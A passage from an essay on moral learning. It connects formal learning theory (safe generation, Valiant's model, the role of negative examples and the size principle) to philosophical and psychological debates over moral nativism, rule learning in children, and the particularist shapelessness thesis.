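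A case from K may later turn out to be in H as well. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that identifying K minus H is sometimes impossible, using a construction in which K contains every case. The promise example works the same way if K is the set of breaches that spare somebody some harm, however little, and H is the set of wrong breaches. Knowing that a breach is in K doesn't help a learner tell whether it is wrong. The only useful examples come from H, and no learner can identify the threshold from examples of wrong breaches alone.

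Producing safe cases can also be impossible, even though Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method always works when there is no harmful set. The difficulty arises because the learner must also eventually stop producing cases if K minus H is empty or finite. Anastasopoulos and colleagues include this rule because a learner with no safe options should not act.

With promises, the teacher can defeat any learner. It begins by marking only the breach at 0 as wrong. If the learner never produces a breach above 0, it fails, because the threshold could be 1. So it must eventually break a promise at higher stakes, say 12. The teacher then marks every breach up to 12 as wrong and waits for the learner to try again. If the learner keeps trying, every breach eventually gets marked, so breaking a promise is always wrong and the learner has done wrong infinitely many times. It could have avoided all wrongdoing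 by always declining, but then it would have been useless if there was a threshold.

The general theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification from positive examples. Suppose some method of safe generation worked for every pair of classes. A learner could use it as it used the auditor, giving it one of the learner's candidates as K and the teacher's examples as H. If the candidate is the target, nothing remains in K minus H and the method must eventually stop. If the candidate includes infinitely many cases outside the target, the method must eventually produce some of them. (If the difference is finite, the learner can make it infinite by replacing each case with infinitely many numbered copies.) The learner could therefore rule out every candidate that is too broad and identify any class, which Gold proved impossible.

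Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a different argument, but it has a gap. They use the method to rank candidates by inclusion, then guess the smallest one that fits the examples. In the case of promises, the learner already knows this ranking, and it doesn't help. Some threshold that fits the examples always covers fewer cases than "always wrong", so the learner never guesses "always wrong".

The impossibility holds for some pairs of classes and not for others. Safe generation is possible in at least these situations:

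- **K and H overlap in only finitely many cases.** The teacher eventually shows all of the overlap. A learner that produces only new cases from K is safe from then on.
- **Every candidate for K contains infinitely many cases outside every candidate for H.** The learner can be cautious about both sets. It takes a candidate for K that is eventually no larger than the true one and a candidate for H that is eventually no smaller, and there is always something left to produce.
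- **The learner can identify both K and H and can also find out whether anything remains.** The second ability is a real addition. Even given complete descriptions of two sets, no program can always decide whether one contains anything that the other lacks, because such a program would also solve Turing's halting problem.

Being cautious about both K and H does not work in general, because subtracting a large candidate for H from a small candidate for K may leave nothing even when the true difference is not empty. The learner would then refuse everything although it had safe options. Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the practical lesson that a very broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, while a narrow one, such as a ban on any answer containing a particular word, is easy to follow.

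### Asking before acting

A learner can ask whether an act is wrong instead of waiting for a teacher to point out wrong acts. A *membership query* is a question about whether the concept applies to a case the learner chooses. Valiant's 1984 paper included such queries in its model. People usually credit that paper with PAC learning, but Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that the original model differs from PAC learning. Valiant's learner sees only random positive examples, but it may ask membership queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a concept that has no false positives and covers all but a fraction ε of the positive cases.

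This suits an agent that must do nothing wrong but may pass up some permissible acts. PAC learning treats both errors alike.

The stricter standard changes which classes are learnable. Suppose that either every act is permitted or exactly one is forbidden. This class has VC dimension 1, because no candidate forbids two acts, and it is PAC learnable. The learner outputs "everything is permitted" unless the sample contains a forbidden act, and 59 labelled examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, as they were for the promise thresholds.

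Valiant's learner sees permitted acts and asks about others, and it will usually be told that those are permitted too. Any remaining act could still be the forbidden one, so the learner can permit hardly anything it has not seen or asked about. If there are 20 yes-or-no features, all 1,048,576 possible cases are equally common, and ε = δ = 0.05, it would have to see or ask about more than 900,000 cases. The agent in the previous section succeeded with this same class by avoiding only the lowest-numbered act it had not yet seen, but it was allowed to make mistakes before that, and there was no limit on how many examples it needed.

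Hanneke and colleagues show exactly which classes are learnable in Valiant's model when each case consists of d yes-or-no features. A class is learnable if and only if, for any set of positive examples, there is a short series of questions whose answers make the examples redundant, because every candidate that agrees with the answers also covers all the examples. Each question may depend on earlier answers, and the number of questions must grow no faster than some polynomial in d.

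The promise thresholds show what such a series can do, although their cases are numbers. If the learner has seen permitted breaches at 7, 20 and 55, it need only ask about 7, because every threshold that permits a breach at 7 also permits the other two. When at most one act is forbidden, the learner has no such shortcut, since learning that one act is permitted doesn't show whether the next one is.

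Hanneke and colleagues also show that some classes that can't be learned in this sense from positive examples alone can be learned if the learner also asks questions. In one class that matters for ethics, considerations come in degrees, and an act is permitted if their weighted total reaches some minimum. With two considerations, each act is a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the permitted acts from the wrong ones. The learner draws the tightest outline around its examples. At some corner of this outline, the two sides that meet there can be extended and closed off by a third line to form a triangle that contains every example and lies entirely on the permitted side. The learner doesn't know which corner this is, so it tries them in turn and asks whether the three corners of each triangle are permitted. If all three are, so is every act inside the triangle.

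For d considerations, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d² and the number of questions roughly as d³. But if each consideration is either present or absent, the class is no longer learnable. One choice of weights permits everything, and for each combination of features, another choice forbids only that combination, so the class includes the hard class above. When considerations come in degrees, the learner succeeds because it can ask about intermediate cases that nobody has met, such as the same breach with slightly less at stake. Moral philosophers ask about invented cases for much the same reason. The method assumes that the answers are correct, and people's verdicts on invented cases may be less reliable than their verdicts on familiar ones.

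### What counts as a negative example

Real moral teaching includes several things that resemble negative labels, such as prohibitions. A prohibition like "do not lie" covers a whole category of acts, so it can rule out far more candidate concepts than a single example can. But if some acts in the category are permissible, the prohibition mislabels them. People also tend to prohibit what others do or are tempted to do, so moral codes rarely mention acts that no one has thought of.

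Blame concerns a particular act, so it is closer to a labelled example. But people often excuse a wrong act done in ignorance or under threat, and they can't blame anyone for an act they don't know about. A learner should therefore treat an act that drew no blame as unlabelled rather than permitted. Even for language, *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone "now-contentious".

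Companies that train chatbots often collect pairs of answers and record which one a person preferred, but the rejected answer isn't necessarily bad. If a teacher ranks a breach with stakes of 60 above one with stakes of 7, every threshold is still possible, since both breaches might be permitted or both wrong. If the teacher instead says that exactly one of the two is permitted, the threshold must lie between 8 and 60. The learner doesn't need to be told which one, because higher stakes make a better excuse under every candidate threshold.

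Without such background agreement, a learner who isn't told which case in each pair falls under the concept may never identify it. Li and colleagues describe two infinite concepts that share no cases, so one positive example would distinguish them. But if a teacher presents an endless series of pairs, each with one case from each concept, and says only that the two cases differ, the series fits both concepts equally well.

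Where the negative examples lie can matter more than how many there are. The wrong breach at 40 and the permitted breach at 41 fix the threshold between them, while a thousand wrong breaches at 3 rule out very few thresholds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives a practical example from training a model to screen chatbots' answers for harmful content. The model was flagging too many harmless answers, so in one experiment the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the rate of false alarms, but the share of harmful answers that the model caught fell by 17 percentage points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The developers then paired every safe answer with an unsafe one that responds to the same request in similar words and at similar length but gives real help towards causing harm.

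A label on a whole answer can also be too coarse. About half of the unsafe answers in the HaloGuard data begin harmlessly, with a caveat or even a refusal, and become harmful later. A learner given only a label for the whole answer has to infer which part made it unsafe. Labels are also sometimes wrong or disputed. When the developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the model, they attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels in the test data and 18.1% to disagreements about policy.

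Collections of examples of wrongdoing also have systematic gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that some harmful messages contain no suspicious words, such as a request that a child keep a conversation secret from their parents, or a friendly offer of money, so a system that looks for harmful words will miss them. Test sets also rarely include messages that mix languages or scripts, so nobody knows how often moderation systems get them wrong. More labels of the usual kind would not fill these gaps, so someone has to notice which kinds of wrongdoing are missing and look for examples of them.

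## How do people learn moral rules from so few examples?

Children see only a small fraction of possible cases labelled right or wrong, yet three-year-olds already apply rules with some subtlety, and adults draw moral distinctions that many of them cannot explain. Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and John Mikhail argue that part of this knowledge is innate, because the examples children meet are too few and too ambiguous to teach it. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, after Noam Chomsky's similar argument about grammar. The moral argument depends on what children actually hear, which Gold's theorem does not address.

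### Distinctions that nobody seems to teach

In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz describes the form of the argument before criticising it. Children of a certain age follow some rule, but they have not met enough evidence to pick it out from its many rivals by general-purpose learning, so they must have an innate capacity, specific to the subject, that narrows the choice. Dwyer applies this argument to the difference between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventional rules, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. From the age of two or three, children treat moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, and their wrongness as less dependent on what an authority says. Parents punish both kinds of violation without explaining the difference, yet children all over the world seem to learn it.

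Mikhail emphasises finer distinctions, such as the one between harming someone as a means and harming them as a foreseen side effect. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman describe a test of this distinction and two others. About 300 people, mostly from English-speaking Western countries, judged 18 pairs of dilemmas, each of which isolated one distinction. In 17 of the pairs, they judged harm to be worse when it was a means, came from an action rather than an omission, or involved touching the victim. When asked to justify their answers, 80% identified the relevant difference in the cases about actions and omissions, but only 30% did in the cases about means and side effects. If most adults cannot state the distinction between means and side effects, they can hardly teach it to children explicitly.

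Prinz replies that children have much better evidence about morality than this suggests. Adults rarely correct a child's grammar, but they constantly correct behaviour, and in different ways for different rules. Parents of three-year-olds tend to respond to moral violations with displays of power and appeals to rights, and to conventional ones with reasoning and appeals to social order. Researchers have found similar differences in Japan and India. A child can therefore tell from the scolding which kind of rule it has broken. Children also have to condemn crimes they have never seen, such as axe murder, but Prinz points out that adults tell them not to harm others, which covers these crimes too. Sterelny, in *Moral Nativism*, similarly argues that adults organise the environment in which the next generation learns.

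Prinz also considers a boy who might have had no moral teaching at all. Victor, about twelve, emerged from a French forest in 1799, and the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard took charge of him. Itard once punished Victor for doing a lesson well, and Victor, who normally submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard took this as proof of a sense of justice. But Itard had already been punishing Victor for theft for some time, and Prinz notes that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

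Nativists reply that a prohibition rarely states its scope. Parents mostly say "no!" or "don't!", according to research on family conversations cited in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023). Even "don't hurt people" leaves open whether a child may let someone get hurt, or hurt someone as a side effect of doing something else. A child who heard the rule a thousand times would still have to choose between a narrow reading and a broad one.

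### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that ordinary statistics can make this choice. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, explains several features of moral rules by general-purpose learning, and the main tool is the *size principle*. Suppose that a rule forbids N kinds of act, and that each example of a violation is a random draw from those N kinds. The chance of drawing any particular kind is 1/N, so the chance of a particular series of n examples is (1/N)ⁿ. A rule that forbids less makes each of its violations more likely to turn up. By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply the odds it gave the narrow rule beforehand by

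(N_wide / N_narrow)ⁿ.

Suppose a narrow rule forbids four ways of hurting someone: hitting, biting, pushing and pinching. A wide rule forbids these and four ways of letting someone get hurt, such as not warning them about a hot stove. A child then sees an adult condemn hitting, biting and pushing. The chance of these three examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the wide one, so the odds shift by a factor of 8 towards the narrow rule. This happens even though no one has told the child that letting someone get hurt is fine, because if the wide rule were correct, it would be a coincidence that all three examples were ways of hurting someone.

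| Examples, all from the narrow rule | Factor favouring the narrow rule | Its probability if both rules began equal | Its probability if the wide rule began ten times as plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 76% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99% |

One example of the other kind, such as an adult condemning someone for not giving a warning, would eliminate the narrow rule.

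May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die at random, rolls it twelve times, and reports over the phone that every roll was less than 6. If the friend picked from five dice, with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 sides, the probability that the die has six sides is about 83%, and it is about 460 times as likely to have six sides as ten.

Nichols treats the distinction between means and side effects the same way. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off a fire alarm, foreseeing that the classmate will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults condemn only intended harms, the size principle favours the narrower rule, which forbids only intended harm. The adults don't need to be able to state the distinction, as long as their examples follow it.

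### Where the examples come from

The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn from the acts the rule forbids. Suppose instead that a parent reacts to whatever the child does. The child hits, bites and pushes, and the parent calls each act wrong. Both rules predict those three labels with certainty, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. This is the set-up of PAC learning, in which the source of cases doesn't depend on the target concept, so a rule's narrowness is not evidence for it.

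Real parents are probably somewhere in between, and they also notice some violations more than others. A blow is easier to see than a failure to warn. If parents were ten times as likely to mention a given way of hurting someone as a given way of letting someone get hurt, each of the child's three examples would have a probability of 10/44 under the wide rule, rather than 1/8. Together, the three examples would then favor the narrow rule by a factor of only about 1.3, instead of 8. A child who does not allow for this will become confident in the narrow rule too quickly. Nichols's account therefore needs facts about how adults choose what to condemn, as well as what they condemn.

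### Learning what kind of rule to expect

Psychologists had already used the size principle to explain how children learn words. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that it also explains how children could learn rules narrower than utilitarian ones from limited and ambiguous evidence. In their experiments, participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred that the rule was *act-based*, meaning that it forbids producing the outcome but not allowing it.

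The size principle seems to require more than one example, since one example only moves the odds 2 to 1 in the table. The participants must have already expected an act-based rule. A nativist could say they were born with this expectation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that the participants learned it, because most of the rules people learn are act-based. Nelson Goodman, who invented *grue*, called such a belief an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what generalisations to expect.

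Ayars and Nichols tested whether people can form overhypotheses about rules.

- In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three *consequence-based* rules, which also forbid allowing an outcome. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing its outcome.
- Another study compared one consequence-based rule with three. Three had the stronger effect on what people expected of the next rule.
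- The last study used examples of laws. Some participants saw laws that punish people even for accidents, and they were more likely to read an unfamiliar rule that way too.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible share of act-based rules as equally likely. After learning k consequence-based rules and no others, it should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) to the next rule being consequence-based, which is two thirds after one rule and four fifths after three. By the same formula, a child who has learned fifty act-based rules and no others would give odds of 51 to 1 that the next is act-based. One intentional violation then raises the odds to 102 to 1, which would explain why participants needed only one.

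The results are puzzling under the same model, because three contrary rules should lower the expectation only from 98% to 93% in someone who has already learned fifty act-based ones. The participants probably treated the experiment's rules as a separate system with its own patterns. The studies also don't establish whether the original bias is innate or learned. They show that experience can change people's expectations about rules, but it could change either kind of expectation.

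### Acts that no rule mentions

Learners also need a policy for acts that nobody has ever mentioned, which are most acts. They could assume that whatever no rule forbids is permitted, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty, or that whatever no rule permits is forbidden, the principle of residual prohibition. Either assumption would have settled the three open cases in the table of eight concepts. A learner who assumed natural liberty would choose the row in which agreement excuses everything, and one who assumed residual prohibition would choose the row in which it excuses nothing.

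Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that people choose between these principles according to how a teacher words the rules. In two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that an unmentioned act was permitted, while the answers of those who had learned permissions did not differ from chance. In a later experiment with 93 participants, the two groups gave very different answers, and a third group, which had learned one rule of each kind, answered more like the group taught prohibitions. Some participants explained that if the act were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". They assumed that the teacher knew the rules and chose the most informative ones to state, so they treated the teacher's silence as evidence that the act was permitted. Later experiments by the same pair found that people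 are less ready to infer that an act is permitted if it could do harm.

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 80 adults. The participants read about a farm with four barns and just two rules for its mice. Half read that the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that the rules forbade both. Participants rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.9 in the first group and 5.7 in the second.

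Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard two prohibitions, 25 out of 35 said that the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. Of those who heard two permissions, 23 out of 34 said it was not okay, which just missed statistical significance. Another group heard that mice *have to* visit the red and yellow barns, and 23 out of 33 of these children said that the green barn was not okay. Forty adults who read the same two obligations mostly denied that the green barn was forbidden. Children and adults can therefore judge the remaining case differently after getting the same examples.

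Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty on practical grounds, arguing that a society that keeps meeting new circumstances can explore them more effectively if people may try whatever no rule forbids. That is a reason to want learners to assume natural liberty, but it does not make a given unmentioned act more likely to be permissible.

### Whom does a rule bind?

Many rules apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. Partington and colleagues also cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists explain such rules by a tribal bias that leads children to assume norms apply only within a group. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

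They told 480 adults about an island of roughly 100 creatures called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and described each as breaking a rule. The participants then judged whether other creatures were breaking it too. The group in the video made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the island's population, depending on the participant. If the rule banned ribbons for everyone, it would be very unlikely for all four offenders to come from a group of 20, but not from a group of 80.

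| Share of the island in the group shown | Applied the rule to the other group | Predicted by the size principle with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |
| 100% | about 70% | 50% |

The answers moved in the direction the principle predicts, and a tribal bias alone would not explain why group size mattered. But people were much more willing to extend the rule to everyone than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of inclusive rules.

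A single prior does not fit these numbers well. A learner would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule to reach 28% in the 20% condition. With the same prior, the learner would be 99% sure of an inclusive rule in the 80% condition, where the actual figure was 48%. Under the size principle, moving from a group of 80 to a group of 20 should cut the odds of an inclusive rule by a factor of 4⁴ = 256, but they fell by a factor of about 2.4. The participants may have had very different priors, in which case their average is a poor guide to any one of them. Or many may have doubted that the video showed a random sample of offenders, which would weaken the inference for the reason given above. The experiment shows that adults notice the size of the group, but it does not show that they weigh it as the size principle predicts.

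Of the 120 children who took part, those aged seven and eight behaved much like the adults. Group size did not affect the judgements of five- and six-year-olds, although it did affect how children stated the rule in their own words. Even in the 20% condition, the five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group about two thirds of the time, so any bias at that age would be against tribalism.

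### Why the size principle needs a prior

The size principle always favors the smallest rule that fits the examples, and the smallest such rule is a bare list of them. A rule that forbids only hitting, biting and pushing gives those three examples a probability of (1/3)³ = 1/27, compared with 1/64 under the narrow rule, so the best hypothesis would not forbid pinching. Partington and colleagues credit this point to the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, who made it about word learning.

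Averaging over all the rules instead of picking the best one does not help much. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible set of the eight acts as an equally plausible rule. After the three examples, each of the five remaining acts has about a 35% probability of being forbidden. The size principle has lowered this from the 50% that a learner with no leanings gave earlier. But pinching gets the same 35% as failing to warn someone about a stove. The learner can see that pinching belongs with hitting only if it considered "ways of hurting someone" more probable than an arbitrary set of acts before it saw any examples. Nichols's examples build in this preference, because the learner considers only two rules and both are sensible.

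### Weighing people's interests, and changing one's mind

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses a different kind of prior. Its learner assumes that people choose according to a weighted sum of their own welfare and other people's, and that the weights follow abstract principles about, for example, kin, group members and strangers. Learning morality then means learning these weights rather than a set of forbidden acts. If an adult gives up 2 units of welfare so that a cousin can gain 3, the weight on the cousin must be at least two thirds of the weight on self. If the same adult will not give up 2 units for a stranger to gain 10, the weight on the stranger must be below one fifth of the weight on self.

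The model is *hierarchical*, meaning that the learner estimates general tendencies and particular weights at the same time. What an adult does for one cousin is evidence about how that adult treats relatives in general, so the learner can predict how the adult will treat relatives it has never met. A few noisy observations from different situations all help estimate the same small set of numbers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that evolution could not have fixed the weights, because some societies treat favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty. But they suggest that humans have an innate capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight.

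Besides working out other people's values, learners have to set their own, and the model includes two ways of doing so. In *external alignment*, learners move their weights towards those of people they care about, as a child does with a parent. On its own, this would gradually average out a society's values, so it cannot explain where new moral ideas come from. In *internal alignment*, learners adjust their general principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Someone who gives outsiders little weight and then befriends one may resolve the inconsistency by giving all outsiders more weight.

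May's main criticism of Nichols is about this kind of change. Nichols allows that different evidence can lead people to more inclusive rules, but the evidence in his account is mostly what parents or society call a violation. A learner who infers rules from a community's verdicts, however rationally, will tend to adopt that community's rules. May's example is the change in American attitudes to gay people. It happened across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so it did not come mainly from new generations learning from more progressive parents. Many people found out that a child, friend or colleague they loved or respected was gay, and then had to ask how they could accept that person's relationship and reject others like it.

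Internal alignment describes much the same process. In learning theory terms, the process gives the learner labelled examples that no teacher supplied. It does not explain why people revised the rule instead of the feeling, since rejecting the friend would also have removed the inconsistency. The learner needs a further tendency to trust one over the other, and whether moral reform counts as progress depends on whether that tendency is a good one.

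### Mikhail's objections

One objection in Mikhail's reply to Nichols is that the statistical account presupposes the concepts it needs, including *agent*, *intention*, *cause* and *wrong*, along with the list of candidate rules and the ability to do the statistics. Nichols admits this about the concepts. The objection is correct, but for most of these concepts it does not support an innate *moral* faculty. Hauser and colleagues, who believe in such a faculty, agree that people represent actions, intentions and causes with general systems that are not specific to morality. *Wrong* is harder to explain. A child can use statistics to learn which acts adults call wrong, but a child who had no idea that rules are binding would only learn to predict what adults say.

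Mikhail also objects that Nichols shows how children might learn moral rules, not how they do. Nativists usually claim that such learning is unlikely given what children experience, not that it is impossible. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that neither side deserves the benefit of the doubt. If that is right, Nichols needs to show more than that children could learn the rules. May suggests that it might count against Nichols's account if artificial learners failed to acquire moral rules under the conditions that children are in.

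Mikhail's remaining objection is that the rules in the experiments are far too simple. Ordinary morality includes justifications and excuses such as self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistake. It also includes a duty to rescue, a ban on unreasonable risks and the principle of double effect. Applying these last three requires comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead.

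A learner using the size principle can find such exceptions, but only slowly. Suppose that 5% of all hitting is in self-defence, and that a child is comparing "hitting is wrong" with "hitting is wrong except in self-defence". Each example of wrongful hitting favours the exception by a factor of only 1/0.95, so it takes 59 examples, none of them in self-defence, to reach odds of 20 to 1. The child could also imagine many irrelevant exceptions, such as one for hitting people in green shoes. If there are a thousand of these, each covering 5% of wrongful hits, then about 48 of them will, by chance, cover none of the 59 examples and be as well supported as the self-defence exception. More examples would eventually rule them out, but children seem to find self-defence a sensible exception and green shoes an absurd one before they have seen that many.

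People might have an innate list of excuses, as Mikhail's view suggests. They might hear adults give an excuse as a reason, which distinguishes it from rival excuses in one step. *Resource rational contractualism* offers another explanation, that moral rules are shortcuts for finding arrangements that everyone could benefit from, and that people can go back to that aim when they face a case the rule was not made for. A learner who knows what a rule is for can work out that an exception for self-defence would be acceptable to everyone and that one for green shoes would serve no purpose.

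All of these explanations give the learner a strong prior, but they differ over whether it comes from evolution, earlier learning or an understanding of other people's interests. A learner could acquire part of its prior from examples by learning overhypotheses, but it would then need a prior over overhypotheses, as the learner who started with "every share equally likely" had. The number of examples a child needs depends more on what the prior contains than on where it came from. A child who expects act-based rules will learn "don't steal" from very few cases. But May points out that people often wrong each other by omission or as a side effect, as with unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A child who expects act-based rules needs more examples of these wrongs than of theft, and adults may well mention them less often.

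## Do moral concepts have a pattern that a finite learner can find?

The learners described so far all look for a pattern in the non-moral facts about an act, such as whether it breaks a promise or whom it harms. Some philosophers doubt that this pattern exists. According to the *shapelessness* thesis, the acts that a moral concept applies to have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms. *Moral particularists*, who doubt that morality consists of principles, have a reason to accept this thesis, because if all and only right acts maximised happiness, "maximising happiness is right" would be a true principle.

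### The argument from competence

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that words that people manage to learn can't be shapeless. They give an example of how facts guide our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we hear that this was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. If we later hear that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

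The argument, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines in detail, has four premises.

1. People who have mastered a moral word can apply it correctly to new cases.
2. They learned to do this from a finite number of examples.
3. The best explanation is that the cases to which the word applies have something in common, which people have picked up.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of the non-moral facts, so what the cases have in common must lie in those facts.

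It follows that there is a non-moral pattern, though it may be enormously complex and nobody may be able to state it.

Wittgenstein's remarks about games seem to count against the third premise. Games resemble each other in overlapping ways, but no single feature is common to all of them. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four games still share the property of having F1, F2 or F3. This answer can seem trivial, because any four things share the property of being one of those four things. Tsu accepts that a disjunction of features is less trivial than a list of items, but asks for evidence that games or wrong acts share such a disjunction.

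Learning theory makes precise the difference between a list of items and a disjunction of features. A list is no help with an item that is not on it, and the class of all finite lists has infinite VC dimension. A disjunction also classifies new items, and 20 features give 2²⁰ possible disjunctions, so the formula for finite classes gives about 340 labelled cases for ε = δ = 0.05.

### A grouping that outsiders cannot see

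John McDowell argued in 1981 that a moral word might group acts in a way that people who don't understand the word can't see. Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, mock a person who is easily hurt, or leave a friend off a guest list, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little holds that we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that the list of relevant facts never seems to end. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

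According to McDowell, people who can extend a moral word to new cases share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their interests, sense of humour and sense of what is outrageous. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

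McDowell's view draws on Wittgenstein's problem about following a rule. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's strange one. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because of inclinations they acquired in training. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell used this against non-cognitivists who divide a word like "cruel" into an attitude and a description that anyone could master without sharing the attitude.

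The table of eight concepts illustrated one part of this problem, which is why a learner needs an inductive bias. The other part is what makes it true that the teacher meant one rule and not the other, if the teacher never thought about numbers above 1000. Learning theory does not address this because it assumes a target that already classifies every case. If the target is how certain judges apply a word, it is only as definite as their inclinations about cases they have not yet considered.

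The need for an inductive bias supports a weaker version of the third premise. A learner that does well on unseen cases, other than by luck, must already have favoured concepts like the target. But the target may still seem to have no pattern to a learner with a different bias, so McDowell can accept the weaker version.

### Prototypes, defaults and shared reactions

Tsu collects several replies to the argument from competence. In one, Jay Garfield argues that any pattern we pick up must be short and clear enough for our limited minds to learn. Nobody has produced such a pattern even for *game*, so Tsu thinks Jackson and colleagues need to explain how people pick up a pattern they can't state. But a rule can be easy to learn even if it is hard to state. A rule that weighs 20 considerations against each other depends on 21 numbers, and few people could say what their own numbers are. A learner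 can still find numbers that fit its examples by adjusting them whenever it makes a mistake.

Another reply comes from Eleanor Rosch's research on how people acquire concepts, which Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, cites. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. But a prototype still gives the concept a pattern. Suppose a learner stores one typical wrong act and one typical permitted act, and classifies each new act by which of the two it resembles more. If it measures resemblance by counting the features on which two acts differ, this is the same as adding up fixed weights for the features. The acts it classifies as wrong have something in common, because they are all closer to the typical wrong act than to the typical permitted one.

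John Horty explains competence by *defaults*, generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu points out that Jackson and colleagues cannot treat flying as the feature that all birds share. But we use this default to infer what something is like once we have classified it as a bird, whereas the argument from competence is about how we classify things.

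A learner could also use defaults to classify acts. It might call an act permitted if the person affected agreed to it, otherwise wrong if it does harm, and otherwise permitted. When each default mentions one feature and the first one that applies decides the case, the list is equivalent to a weighted sum in which earlier defaults have much larger weights than later ones, so exceptions of this kind are not an obstacle to learning.

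McDowell's own reply is harder to answer. If wrong acts are united by how we react to them, they may have nothing else in common. Tsu notes that McDowell claims only that a non-moral pattern need not exist, while Jackson and colleagues claim that one must. People's reactions come from finite brains responding to facts, so presumably some finite rule connects the facts to the reactions. But that rule might be as long as a description of a brain. An outsider could hardly learn it from a few examples, though someone with a similar brain and upbringing would not need to learn it.

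### What supervenience guarantees

Another argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith starts from the platitude that words apply because of how things are. We expect a relevant non-moral difference wherever there is a moral one. People who defend abortion, for example, have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they do not object to spectacles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had no non-moral pattern, it would be incredible that we apply "right" to them so consistently.

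Philosophers usually express part of this platitude as *supervenience*, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that supervenience is strictly a claim about how moral and non-moral facts vary together. It does not alone show that moral facts depend on non-moral ones.

Supervenience gives a learner almost no help. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features include everything that matters morally. Supervenience then requires only that each of the 2²⁰ possible cases has a single verdict. Every way of sorting the cases meets this requirement, so the function from facts to verdicts could be a table with a million unrelated entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that particularists and generalists generally agree not to count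 such functions as moral principles, since they are massively disjunctive, include irrelevant facts and explain nothing.

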